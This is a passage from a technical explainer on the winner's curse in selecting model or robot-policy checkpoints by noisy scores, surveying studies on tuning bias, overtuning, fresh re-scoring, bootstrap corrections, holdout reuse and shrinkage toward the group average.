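No one has yet tested the winner's curse directly in a robot world model. The closest measurements come from ordinary machine learning, where developers choose among noisy scores when they tune hyperparameters. They train a model with many different settings, test each version on the same held-out examples (the validation set), and keep the most accurate one. If they report that accuracy, it is too high on average, for the same reason that the top score among 20 checkpoints is too high.

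Tuning usually involves only one of the two errors in a simulator's score, the sampling error, and this causes the selection bias. Validation examples normally come from the same source as the test data, so there is no equivalent of simulator error. Researchers can also repeat a whole search many times and check every winner on new data, which would take far too long on a physical robot.

### Good scores on pure noise

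Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned two types of classifier on random data. Each data set had 40 samples in two equal groups, and each sample consisted of 6,000 random numbers standing in for gene measurements, so no classifier could do better than 50% error on new samples. They tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, trains on the rest and tests on the held-out part. Over at least 1,000 data sets, the winning configuration's cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one type and 41.7% for the other, about 12 and 8 points too low.

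A calculation in the paper shows why this is almost unavoidable. Suppose that K configurations are equally good and that their estimates are independent, each as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that none of the estimates is too high is then (1/2)^K, or about one in a million for 20 configurations.

Varma and Simon removed nearly all the bias with nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire tuning process without the samples used for the final test. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Stone had already defined this procedure and that Varma and Simon's contribution was to show how large the bias can be.

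Developers tune more than the settings they search automatically. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that trying different ways of preparing data is also tuning, though people often don't realize or report it. Trimming robot demonstrations in several ways and keeping the best result would count. Trying several types of policy would also count, and *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* distinguishes this source of bias from the tuning of each type.

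### Searching until the model gets worse

A setting with an inflated score can still be a good choice, but tuning can also make the choice worse. Training can overfit, meaning that it fits a model to accidents of the training data. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010), the usual reference on this problem, shows that tuning can do the same with the data used for scoring. Any score from a limited sample has some variance, so a search moves towards settings that the sample happens to favor.

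They demonstrated this on artificial data, for which they could compute each classifier's true error. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 points. On each one, an optimizer adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

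In the running example, by contrast, testing more checkpoints always led to a better winner on average. That calculation assumed that the developer had no reason to expect later candidates to be worse than earlier ones. An optimizer, however, makes its large real improvements in its early steps. Once the settings are close to their best values, a step that only follows the noise will usually make them worse.

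Cawley and Talbot found a similar effect on 13 standard benchmarks. They compared two versions of a classifier, one with a single scale for all input features and one with a separate scale for each feature. The flexible version can imitate the simple one by making all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it would do at least as well. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most benchmarks, and the flexible version on only one. On the heart benchmark, the flexible version looked better during tuning, with a cross-validated squared error of 37.0 against 42.6, but it misclassified 22.8% of the test examples, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

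The paper also argues that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in an estimate used for selection. By that reasoning, a simulator whose scores are off by a similar amount for every policy can rank policies better than a handful of real trials, which are unbiased but noisy.

### Comparisons that favor the noisiest method

Inflation also distorts comparisons between methods. Cawley and Talbot examined the shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then estimating the error by cross-validation with the settings fixed. On all 13 benchmarks, the shortcut gave a lower error estimate than repeating the tuning in every round, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The classifier had only two settings to tune, yet the bias was often as large as the typical difference between competing methods.

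Another shortcut, common in published work at the time, was to tune hyperparameters on the first five random splits and then use the median settings to measure the error on every split, including those five. Three classifiers were statistically indistinguishable under strict evaluation, but when Cawley and Talbot applied the shortcut to only one of them, it appeared significantly better than the other two.

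The comparison was unfair even when every method used the same shortcut, because one classifier gained significantly more from it than another on five benchmarks. To see why, the researchers deliberately made one classifier's tuning noisier. It then performed poorly under strict evaluation, but the shortcut hid the problem. Taking the median of five results smoothed out the noise, so the least reliable tuning procedure benefited most.

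A developer can make a similar mistake when comparing two training recipes by their best checkpoints. Suppose every checkpoint has a true success rate of 60% and is tested on 50 rollouts. If one recipe saves 20 checkpoints and the other saves 5, the first recipe's top score will be about five percentage points higher on average, even though the recipes are equally good.

### An inflated score and a worse choice

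*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines the two kinds of harm separately. Meta-overfitting is the inflation of the winner's score, and test regret is the regret among the configurations tried. The paper also defines overtuning, which is the performance lost by continuing a search after it had found a better configuration.

A made-up search over four checkpoints shows how the three differ. The current leader is the checkpoint with the highest score so far.

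| Order of testing | Score | True success rate | Becomes the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | yes |
| 2 | 66% | 64% | yes |
| 3 | 62% | 67% | no |
| 4 | 72% | 61% | yes |

The final choice is checkpoint 4, whose score is inflated by 11 points. Its regret is 6 points because its true score is 6 points below that of checkpoint 3, the best checkpoint. Overtuning is 3 points because it compares the final choice only with earlier leaders, and the best of those, checkpoint 2, has a true score 3 points higher than checkpoint 4.

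To compare searches on different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest true improvement that any leader achieved over the first configuration. Here that improvement was 8 points (from 56% to 64%), so the relative overtuning is 3/8, or 0.38. A value above 1, which they call severe, means that the search ended with a configuration worse than its first.

The researchers applied these definitions to seven published collections of tuning results, which recorded both validation and test performance. About 60% of searches had no overtuning, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

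These percentages leave out the 38.5% of searches that improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by a number near zero gives meaningless results. If none of the excluded searches ended below their starting point, severe cases would make up about 6% of all searches. But the exclusion removes every search in which the first configuration was truly the best and a lucky later one replaced it, so the share of all searches could be higher or lower than 10%.

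The relative measure can also make a small loss look serious. A search that gains 0.2 percentage points and then loses 0.3 counts as severe overtuning, though few users would notice the difference. The 10% figure measures how often tuning erased its own gains, not how much accuracy was lost.

### What makes overtuning more likely

One of the seven collections was large and systematic enough to separate the causes. It contains 14,400 searches of 500 random configurations each, with different learning methods, amounts of data and ways of scoring. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to estimate the effect of each factor:

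- Increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 examples cut the odds of overtuning by almost half.
- Averaging 25 validation scores from repeated cross-validation, instead of using one split, cut the odds by 38%.
- CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, had five times the odds of a simple linear method.
- The odds rose with the number of configurations tried, then leveled off.
- Scoring by predicted probabilities instead of by right and wrong answers made overtuning slightly more common, but less than half as large in relative terms when it occurred.

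In the fitted models, CatBoost tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single split has an inflation of 5.1 percentage points and a regret of 1.8. With 5,000 examples, these fall to 2.5 and 0.7. The figures are approximate because the models treat the effects of the different factors as additive.

The single split sets aside 100 of the 500 examples for validation. For a model with 80% accuracy, the noise from 100 examples has a standard deviation of 4 points. For 500 configurations, the formula for equally good candidates with independent errors predicts about 12 points of inflation. The estimate of 5.1 points is less than half that, as expected when configurations differ in true accuracy and share the same validation examples.

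Inflation and regret can move in opposite directions. In another experiment in this collection, some searches drew a new random split for each configuration instead of using one split for all. When each score came from a single split and measured how well the classifier ranked positive cases above negative ones, drawing new splits raised inflation by 5.5 points but lowered regret by 0.6 points.

The earlier formula for shared errors would predict a rise in both, because it assumes that every pair of candidates shares the same amount of error. With one fixed split, similar configurations probably share more error than dissimilar ones, so a group of poor configurations can look good at once. New splits make the errors within such a group less alike, so its members are less likely to look good together. But across all the settings in the collection, new splits made overtuning slightly more common.

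### When tuning on the test set does little harm

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, present evidence that the problem is often small. They chose settings by test-set performance, which breaks the textbook rule. They tuned eight neural network architectures on each of five benchmarks, with 30 random configurations per search. They ran each search 30 times with new random splits, training 36,000 models in total.

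In every search, they picked one configuration by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, then compared the test accuracies of the two. The validation and test sets were random halves of the same held-out data, so neither rule should find better configurations on average. The average gap between the two test accuracies is therefore the inflation from choosing a configuration and reporting its accuracy on the same data.

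The table averages this gap over the eight architectures. The fourth column is the standard deviation of one model's sampling noise, calculated from the test set size and the typical accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation | Noise in one accuracy | Inflation divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.12 points | 0.23 points | 0.5 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.7 |
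| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points | 1.0 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 |
| RTE (textual inference) | 509 | 1.8 points | 2.1 points | 0.9 |

Thirty equally good configurations with independent errors would have given a ratio of inflation to noise of 2.0. The measured ratios are a quarter to a half of that, so the worst-case formula would have overestimated the inflation. The inflation was small on these large test sets, but it would be larger for robot policies scored on few rollouts. If the same ratios held for a score from 50 rollouts, which has 6.9 points of noise, inflation would be about 4 to 7 points.

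Rankings of the eight architectures hardly changed when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places, and their accuracies differed by only 0.14 and 0.30 points, respectively. The top architecture stayed the same on every benchmark.

The result was very different when the researchers tuned only one architecture on the test set and the rest on the validation set. In 18 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the architecture tuned on the test set overtook a rival that had ranked above it.

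### Why the two results are compatible

Schneider and colleagues report frequent overtuning, while Fregonara and colleagues find little harm. Much of the difference comes from what they measured. The first study counts how often a search gave up a better configuration, however small the loss. The second averages the inflation in percentage points and then ranks architectures, each represented by the best of its 30 configurations. A search can often pick the wrong configuration without changing which architecture ranks first.

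The two studies' evaluation sets also differed in size. A single split in the first study's most detailed data had between 100 and 1,000 validation examples, compared with 509 to 11,040 in the second. Even within the second study, inflation was about 15 times larger on RTE than on CIFAR-10.

How much the candidates differ also matters. On CIFAR-10, the same configuration had the best validation and test accuracy in almost half of the searches, probably because one configuration was often clearly the best. On MRPC, the same configuration was best on both in only about one search in eight. The architectures also differed enough that a bias of one or two points did not change their order.

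The rankings were stable mostly because all architectures were tuned on the test set in the same way, which raised their accuracies by similar amounts. The increases still differed somewhat, ranging on RTE from 1.3 points for the strongest architecture to 2.8 for the weakest. This fits Cawley and Talbot's warning that the same procedure can favor some methods more than others.

The stable rankings are also averages over 30 repeated searches, whereas a developer usually has only one. In a single search, tuning everything on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary variation between searches changed the order of more pairs, 2.5 to 7.2.

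The reassuring result about rankings does not cover a developer with 20 checkpoints and 50 rollouts of each, who is worse off on all three counts. The evaluation set is only a tenth the size of the smallest in the table, neighboring checkpoints may differ by only a few points, and the winner is often compared with a policy already in use, whose success rate was not selected as the highest of many.

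### A lunar lander trained in a world model

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, measured inflation in policies trained inside a learned simulator. Their task was LunarLander, a simple computer game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land softly on a pad. They trained a world model on 872 games played by people, then trained a policy entirely on the world model's predictions. For comparison, they trained a model-free policy, which learned by playing the actual game.

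For each method, they saved 20 checkpoints and ran each one for 100 episodes of the actual game. They selected the checkpoint with the highest average return (the total of rewards and penalties in an episode). They then tested both selected checkpoints on 100 new episodes.

| | Return on the selection episodes | Return on new episodes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained in the world model | 217.5 | 189.5 | 28.0 |
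| Model-free policy | 193.0 | 183.7 | 9.4 |
| Lead of the world-model policy | 24.4 | 5.9 | |

On the selection episodes, the policy trained in the world model seemed clearly better than its rival. On new episodes, its lead was 5.9 points, with a 95% interval from −23.6 to +32.2, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a moderate one favoring either policy. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that this policy beat its rival. The current version withdraws that claim and reports that the policy matches its rival with about one sixty-fifth of the real training data.

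The selected checkpoint scored lower on the second set of episodes because it had been lucky on the first. Both sets came from the same game with different random starts. World-model error cannot explain the drop, because the researchers used the world model for training but took all the scores in the table from the actual game. If they had selected checkpoints by their returns inside the world model, simulator error could have added to the inflation.

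The sizes of the drops are uncertain. The interval's width suggests a standard error of about 10 points for each policy's average on new episodes. Errors of that size would inflate the winner's return by about 19 points if the 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent. The observed drops of 28 and 9 lie on either side of that figure. One set of new episodes is not enough to show that selection inflated one method's score more than the other's.

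The number of candidates is also larger than 20, because the researchers trained policies in nine versions of the world model and saved 20 checkpoints from each, for a total of 180. They preferred a version whose safest checkpoint also performed well over the one with the highest return, 223.3. Choosing partly by another measure probably reduced the inflation, but it makes the number of candidates hard to define.

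### Searching 108 statistics for a predictor

Smolyanskiy and Shock also looked for a way to choose checkpoints of the world model itself without playing the game. A planner used the world model to search for good actions at every step. As training continued, the planner's return in the game collapsed in some runs, including five of a group of eight that differed only in their random seed. The world model's prediction error on recorded data kept falling, so it could not be used to detect the collapse.

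Returns from short tests were also a poor guide for choosing checkpoints. Each checkpoint played 20 episodes, which gave its average a standard error of roughly 18 to 27 points. One early checkpoint averaged 173.5, while the average over it and its neighbors stayed below 100. Picking the highest single result would have favored outliers like this one.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers proposed the Reward Observability Fraction to solve the problem. This statistic measures how much of the world model's reward prediction depends on features that upcoming observations can reveal. In one training run, it had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the planner's return, and the researchers concluded that it could select good checkpoints. In further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79. A warning rule based on the statistic, fixed in advance and applied to 13 later runs,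 caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm. The researchers withdraw this claim too in the current version.

The researchers then widened the search to 108 candidate predictors by summarizing each of 27 measurements of the world model in four ways (its average, final value, largest drop and trend). They compared these with the planner's results in 17 training runs. The best candidate, the trend in the error of predicted total reward, had a rank correlation of 0.82 in absolute value.

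A correlation of 0.82 would be impressive for a predictor chosen in advance, but this one was the best of 108, so the researchers used a permutation test to measure how high the best correlation could be by luck alone. They repeatedly shuffled the results among the runs, which removed any real connection with the statistics, and recorded the highest of the 108 correlations each time. No candidate exceeded the resulting threshold, which ranged from 0.755 to 0.882 depending on the comparison.

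These thresholds are high because there were few runs. If all 108 statistics were useless and independent, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.63 over 17 runs, and about 0.76 over the 11 runs trained only on human play. Many of the statistics are closely related, so the effective number of independent statistics is smaller.

The best candidate then failed on new data. In 12 further training runs, its correlations with the two measures of collapse were −0.17 and −0.09. The error it tracks improved in 10 of those runs, including some in which the planner collapsed.

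The search covers one game and a few dozen related measurements, so it does not rule out a useful offline statistic elsewhere. *RACE* ranked robot checkpoints fairly well without any rollouts, but it only had to order checkpoints within a run, not predict which runs would collapse. For LunarLander, Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that developers have to test the planner in the game, and suggest reserving a small number of episodes to do so.

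## Re-scoring the winner on fresh scenes or in a second simulator

Smolyanskiy and Shock ran each of their two winners on 100 new episodes and found that the original scores were inflated. The same correction works inside a learned simulator. The developer picks the top checkpoint using one set of starting scenes and random seeds, reruns it on another set, and reports the new score.

### What a fresh score corrects

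Call the winning checkpoint *w* and its score on the new scenes S′. The new score has the same three components as the old one:

S′_w = T_w + M_w + ε′_w

The new noise, ε′, averages zero because, unlike the old noise, it had no influence on which checkpoint won. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) gives the general rule that an estimate that is unbiased for every option is also unbiased for whichever option is chosen using separate data. But the simulator error M_w remains, because the simulator and the judge have not changed.

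In the running example, re-scoring on fresh scenes lowers the winner's score from 78.5% to 69.4% on average by removing 9.1 points of rollout noise. The true success rate is 64.7%, and more fresh scenes cannot reduce the remaining 4.7 points of inflation, for the same reason that sample splitting failed in the examples of Bastani and colleagues.

Re-scoring needs new scenes as well as new seeds. A checkpoint can win partly because many of the 50 scenes happened to suit it, and rerunning it on the same scenes would preserve that luck. If scene luck made up half of the noise variance, new seeds alone would leave 4.5 of the 9.1 points. New scenes also need new real images, which a team may run out of before it runs out of computing time.

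A fresh score estimates the true success rate of the winner, which may not be the best candidate. Without simulator error, the score is on average lower than the best candidate's true rate by the regret, the gap between the two policies' true rates. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) describes this as the negative bias of choosing with one sample and estimating with another. The bias matters only to someone who wants to know how good the best candidate is.

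### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

Suppose the developer can afford only 1,000 rollouts in total. Each rollout spent on reporting is then unavailable for choosing.

| Rollouts per checkpoint for choosing | Rollouts for reporting | Winner's true success rate | Expected reported score | Standard error of the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 64.7% | 78.5% | not valid after selection |
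| 45 | 100 | 64.6% | 69.2% | 4.6 points |
| 40 | 200 | 64.5% | 68.9% | 3.3 points |
| 25 | 500 | 63.9% | 67.7% | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 800 | 62.7% | 65.5% | 1.7 points |

Reserving 100 to 200 rollouts for re-scoring removes most of the inflation and lowers the winner's true success rate by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Reserving half or more is a poor choice. The reported scores in the last rows are closer to the truth only because the winner is chosen more randomly, so the selection favors simulator error less.

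Reserving data for re-scoring can have a larger downside when the same data is also needed for other purposes. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque of 118 data sets, in which holding out a separate set to select the winner led to worse models.

The reserved scenes stay fresh only if the developer accepts the result. Suppose the developer instead runs the top three checkpoints on 200 reserved scenes each and reports the highest score. If all three have the same true success rate in the simulator, picking the highest score again inflates the result, by about 2.8 points on average.

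### Dropping weak checkpoints early

If all 20 checkpoints get the same number of rollouts, many of the rollouts go to checkpoints with little chance of winning. In staged elimination, the developer tests every checkpoint briefly, drops the weakest and uses the remaining rollouts on the leaders.

For example, the developer could run each checkpoint 20 times, keep the best five, and run each of those another 80 times. This takes 800 rollouts and leaves 200 for a fresh score. By a normal approximation, the winner's true success rate averages 65.1%, compared with 64.5% when all 20 checkpoints get 40 rollouts each. Dividing rollouts equally would take about 1,450 to reach the same average. The finalists' scores are still inflated because luck helped them through both stages, so the winner should be re-scored on the 200 fresh rollouts.

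A statistical rule can decide which candidates to drop, so that nobody has to fix the number of survivors in advance. Hoeffding races, which Maron and Moore introduced in 1994, put a confidence interval around every candidate's score and drop those whose interval lies entirely below the leader's. The intervals are wide because they don't assume any particular shape for the noise. After 50 rollouts, a 95% interval extends 19 points either way, so a checkpoint would have to trail the leader by more than 38 points to be dropped. In the running example, 38 points is about the expected gap between the best and worst of the 20 scores. Ariq and Ahmad had the same difficulty when they used Hoeffding intervals on real outcomes. They settled 13.2% of decisions on the running task and none on the walking task with their largest budget.

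Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, use a less cautious rule. After each batch of tests, they resample the results many times and drop a candidate if it does worse than the current leader in more than 99% of the resamples. In the running example, this would drop roughly a third of the checkpoints after 50 rollouts. In their tuning experiments, it typically made the search two to five times faster. They call the rule a heuristic, partly because it ignores the chance that the current leader leads only by luck.

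### Estimating the inflation by resampling

A developer with no spare scenes can estimate the inflation from existing results. The bootstrap correction that Tsamardinos and colleagues designed for tuning also applies here because it needs only a table of outcomes. In the running example, the table has a row for each of the 50 scenes and a column for each of the 20 checkpoints, and each entry records success or failure. All checkpoints must have started from the same scenes.

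1. Draw 50 rows at random with replacement. Some scenes will appear several times, and about 18 will not appear at all.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest success rate on the drawn rows.
3. Record that checkpoint's success rate on the scenes left out of the draw.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the recorded rates.

The average is the corrected score, and the estimated inflation is the original top score minus this average. Because the method repeats the selection step, it accounts for checkpoints that differ in skill or tend to fail on the same scenes. If one checkpoint is so much better that it wins every draw, the correction is close to zero, as it should be.

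The correction is slightly too strong for small sets of scenes. Because a resample repeats some scenes and omits others, its scores are about as noisy as scores from 25 scenes. The developer used 50 scenes, so the actual choice was better than the typical choice in a resample. In the running example, the corrected score would average about 67.7%, compared with 69.4% for a fresh test. The corrected score is closer to the true 64.7%, but only by accident, since resampling the simulator's results can't be used to detect the simulator's errors.

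If the table contains several rollouts from one scene, each draw must include all of them or none, because their outcomes are related. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster version that resamples whole groups of examples.

An older shortcut by Tibshirani and Tibshirani divides the scenes into groups and estimates the inflation by comparing the overall winner with the best checkpoint in each group. This correction can fail when each group has only one scene. Some checkpoint will nearly always have succeeded on that scene, so the estimated inflation is roughly the winner's entire failure rate. Subtracting it would reduce a winning score of 78.5% to about 57%, below the average checkpoint's true rate. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the same flaw could turn a 70% error rate into an impossible 140%.

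When new scenes are available, a fresh test is simpler and easier to explain. The bootstrap is most useful for correcting old results.

### Scenes that a team consults many times

If a team keeps testing new checkpoints on the same reserved scenes and adjusting its training in response, those scenes eventually give no better an estimate of a policy's performance than the scenes used to pick the winner.

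In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) address this by limiting what each test reveals. Their method, Thresholdout, gives the developer free use of a set of working scenes but no direct access to the reserved ones. For each new checkpoint, a program compares the scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer receives the reserved-set score with random noise added.

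Short answers help because they limit how many checkpoints the developer could choose next. After *k* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers, and so at most 2^k possible next checkpoints. The chance of a badly misleading result is therefore at most 2^k times what it would be for a checkpoint fixed in advance. With 1,000 reserved scenes, the chance of overrating a checkpoint by 15 points remains negligible even after ten answers. With 50 scenes, the standard (Hoeffding) bound on that chance is 11% for a checkpoint fixed in advance, and after four answers the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

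Thresholdout has a similar problem with small sets. If the same checkpoint is scored on two sets of 50 scenes, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 9.8 points from chance alone. The average inflation from rollout noise in the running example is 9.1 points, so Thresholdout could not distinguish a typical inflated winner from an ordinary fluctuation.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions where entrants submit repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their best score. The leaderboard changes only if a new entry beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, so the entrant learns nothing from small fluctuations. In the version without settings to tune, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two entries' scores on the same examples. For two checkpoints tested on the same 50 scenes,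 that is about 10 percentage points, or five scenes, and less if they tend to fail on the same ones.

To test the rule, Blum and Hardt submitted random answers to yes-or-no questions, kept the sets that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the combined entry scored much better than chance, but it still got only 50% right on 8,000 other questions. The apparent gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, as inflation does for a fixed list of equally good candidates.

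The Ladder therefore keeps repeated testing from making the winner's curse much worse, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from picking the top score. A checkpoint that beats the previous best by the required margin has often been lucky, and the leaderboard shows its raw score. The team still needs an untouched set of scenes for the final report.

Honest repeated use of the same test scenes may do little damage in practice. Blum and Hardt applied their rule, the Ladder, to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on predicting photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry is well above their previous best are already following the Ladder without knowing it. The protection weakens if several people keep separate records on the same scenes. *Toward a Better Understanding of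 Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Choosing in one simulator and scoring in another

None of these methods affects simulator error, because they all use the same world model and judge. A developer could try to remove this error by choosing the winner in simulator A and then scoring it in a separately trained simulator B.

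Double Q-learning uses the same idea. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is, and it repeatedly relies on its highest estimate, which is subject to the winner's curse. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick an action and the other to estimate that action's value. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) traces this double estimator to Stone, who also defined nested cross-validation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that the double estimate is unbiased when all actions are equally good and the errors are independent.

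For simulators, the method works if simulator B is right on average across the candidates and its error on each checkpoint is independent of simulator A's error on that checkpoint. Errors on different checkpoints within one simulator may still be related. In the running example, the winner's score in B would then average 64.7%, its true success rate.

If the errors of the two simulators have a correlation ρ, and σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations, the inflation that remains after a fresh test in B is

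remaining inflation = ρ × σ_A × σ_B / √(τ² + σ_A² + σ²) × c_N

| Correlation between the simulators' errors | Expected score in simulator B | Remaining inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.7% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 67.1% | 2.4 points |
| 0.8 | 68.5% | 3.8 points |
| 1 (same errors) | 69.4% | 4.7 points |

Even with a correlation of zero, the score is right only on average. Simulator B's error on this checkpoint has a standard deviation of 5 points, and more rollouts in B won't reduce it. The error is larger if the second simulator is poor. *RoboScape* (2025) scored saved versions of one policy in three world models, with 100 runs each, on an object-lifting task. The paper's own model had a correlation of 0.953 with the reference simulator, but the other two had low correlations, so their scores would be of little use for judging a winner.

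Comparing the two simulators' scores does not show how much error they share. Suppose that, with unlimited rollouts, the scores of many checkpoints in A and B have a correlation of 0.75. That fits the running example with an error correlation of 0.5. It fits equally well if the errors are independent and smaller (3.5 points) and the checkpoints differ more in skill (6.1 points), because the scores would have the same spread and correlation in both cases.

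Simulator B could also help choose the checkpoint. If the developer ran every checkpoint 50 times in each simulator and picked the one with the highest average, the winner's true success rate would rise from 64.7% to 66.0% if the simulators' errors were independent, or to 65.7% if they had a correlation of 0.5. But B's score for the winner would then no longer be independent of the selection. Even on fresh scenes, the average of the two simulators would overstate the winner's success rate by 3.0 percentage points if their errors were independent, and by more if they were correlated.

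### Errors that simulators share

Independent errors are hard to obtain because developers often build world models from the same parts. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), a popular version of double Q-learning for neural networks uses a delayed copy of the network as its second estimator, which removes only part of the bias. An earlier or fine-tuned version of simulator A would likewise be a weak choice for simulator B.

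Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, come closest to a cross-check between world models. They ran three robot policies on 17 tasks in five world models and compared the results with published real-robot success rates. All five models had the same training videos, the same judge and the same starting point for the image-compression network. In a fast setting that generates each frame in two steps, three of the five ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The other two, whose compression networks were also trained to make future frames easier to predict, ranked all three policies correctly.

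A majority vote among the five would therefore have picked the wrong policy of the two. Of the ten possible pairs of world models, six disagree on the order, which would at least have warned the developer. Three of the four pairs that agree have the order wrong and would have misled the developer. The study used one training run of each world model and did not test choosing a winner in one model and scoring it in another.

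Using the same judge in both simulators can raise every score. Scardecchia and Yang tested their judge, a vision-language model, on 48 videos of real robot attempts. It recognized all 24 successes but also marked 6 of the 24 failures as successes. If it passed a quarter of all failures, a checkpoint that truly succeeds 60% of the time would score 70% in each of two perfect world models. Using a different judge with simulator B would avoid repeating the same mistakes, though the two judges may have similar weaknesses.

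World models can err in the same direction even when their designs differ. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with a real robot on three tasks, and both models tended to make the tasks easier, though there were only five real rollouts per task and policy. Zhang and colleagues provide a larger example. When one policy tried to arrange blocks by size in the RoboTwin simulator, 66% of its attempts failed at grasping the small block. In six of the seven world models, that figure was between 6% and 30%. A checkpoint that had fixed this weakness would get too little credit in any of those six.

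Training several copies of a model with different random seeds does not solve the problem. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors on top of one fixed image encoder for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose 2.8-fold, but disagreement among the predictors fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. None of the predictors used the block's response to earlier pushes, so they all missed the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak expect a more varied set of predictors would miss it too.

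The tests covered predictions one step ahead, not policy scores. One measure did respond to the slippery floor, where the gap between the predicted frame and the actual next frame doubled. Only real outcomes can reveal an error common to all the simulators, so the winner still needs some trials on the real robot.

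## Shrinking scores towards the group average

In the running example, the winner scored 78.5%, which was 18.5 points above the group average, but only about a quarter of that lead was skill. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each score towards the group average, with less reliable scores moving further. Smith and Winkler described their Bayesian version in *The Optimizer's Curse* as "disciplined skepticism". Unlike a fresh test in the same simulator, shrinkage can also correct for simulator error, but only if the developer knows how large that error usually is.

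### The formula

Suppose the true success rates follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ². Each score has a normal error with mean zero and variance *v*, which is the sum of the simulator-error variance σ_M² and the noise variance σ². For a checkpoint with score S, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a true rate T proportional to

exp(−(T − m)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(S − T)²/(2v))

The first factor measures how common such a true rate is in the group, and the second how likely it is to produce the score. The product is largest where (T − m)²/τ² + (S − T)²/v is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (T − m)/τ² = (S − T)/v, and solving for T gives

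corrected score = m + h × (S − m), where h = τ²/(τ² + v)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve, so this most probable value is also the expected true success rate. The fraction *h*, used earlier to split a lead into skill and luck, is the score's reliability. In the running example, *h* is 25/98, or about 0.26, so the winner's corrected score is 60 + (25/98) × 18.5, or 64.7%.

The next table compares three explanations of the winning score. A lower sum of squares means a more probable explanation.

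| Possible true rate | Skill above average, in standard deviations | Error, in standard deviations | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78.5% (all skill) | 3.7 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 60% (all error) | 0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 64.7% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

The standard deviation of the true rate around the corrected score is √(h × v), or 4.3 points. Most of that precision comes from knowing the group average, since guessing 60% for every checkpoint would give a typical error of 5 points. If the company already has a policy that succeeds 68% of the time, the winner has about a 22% chance of beating it.

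### Why the correction allows for selection

The formula accounts for the winner's curse even though it doesn't use the fact that this checkpoint had the top score. If the developer knows *m* and τ, and the errors are independent, the other scores in a group contain no further information about this checkpoint's true rate. Suppose we collected every checkpoint that scored 78.5% across many groups of 20. Some would have the top score in their group and others wouldn't, but the average true rate would be 64.7% in both cases.

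*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that the highest corrected score has zero inflation when averaged over all possible sets of scores. Given all the scores, each checkpoint's expected true rate equals its corrected score. The scores also determine which checkpoint has the highest corrected score, so the equality holds for that checkpoint too. A similar argument shows that no other way of choosing from the same scores leads to a better policy on average.

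The proof holds only if the developer's assumptions about the group are correct. If the developer assumes the policies vary more than they do, the calculated reliability is too high and the scores shrink too little.

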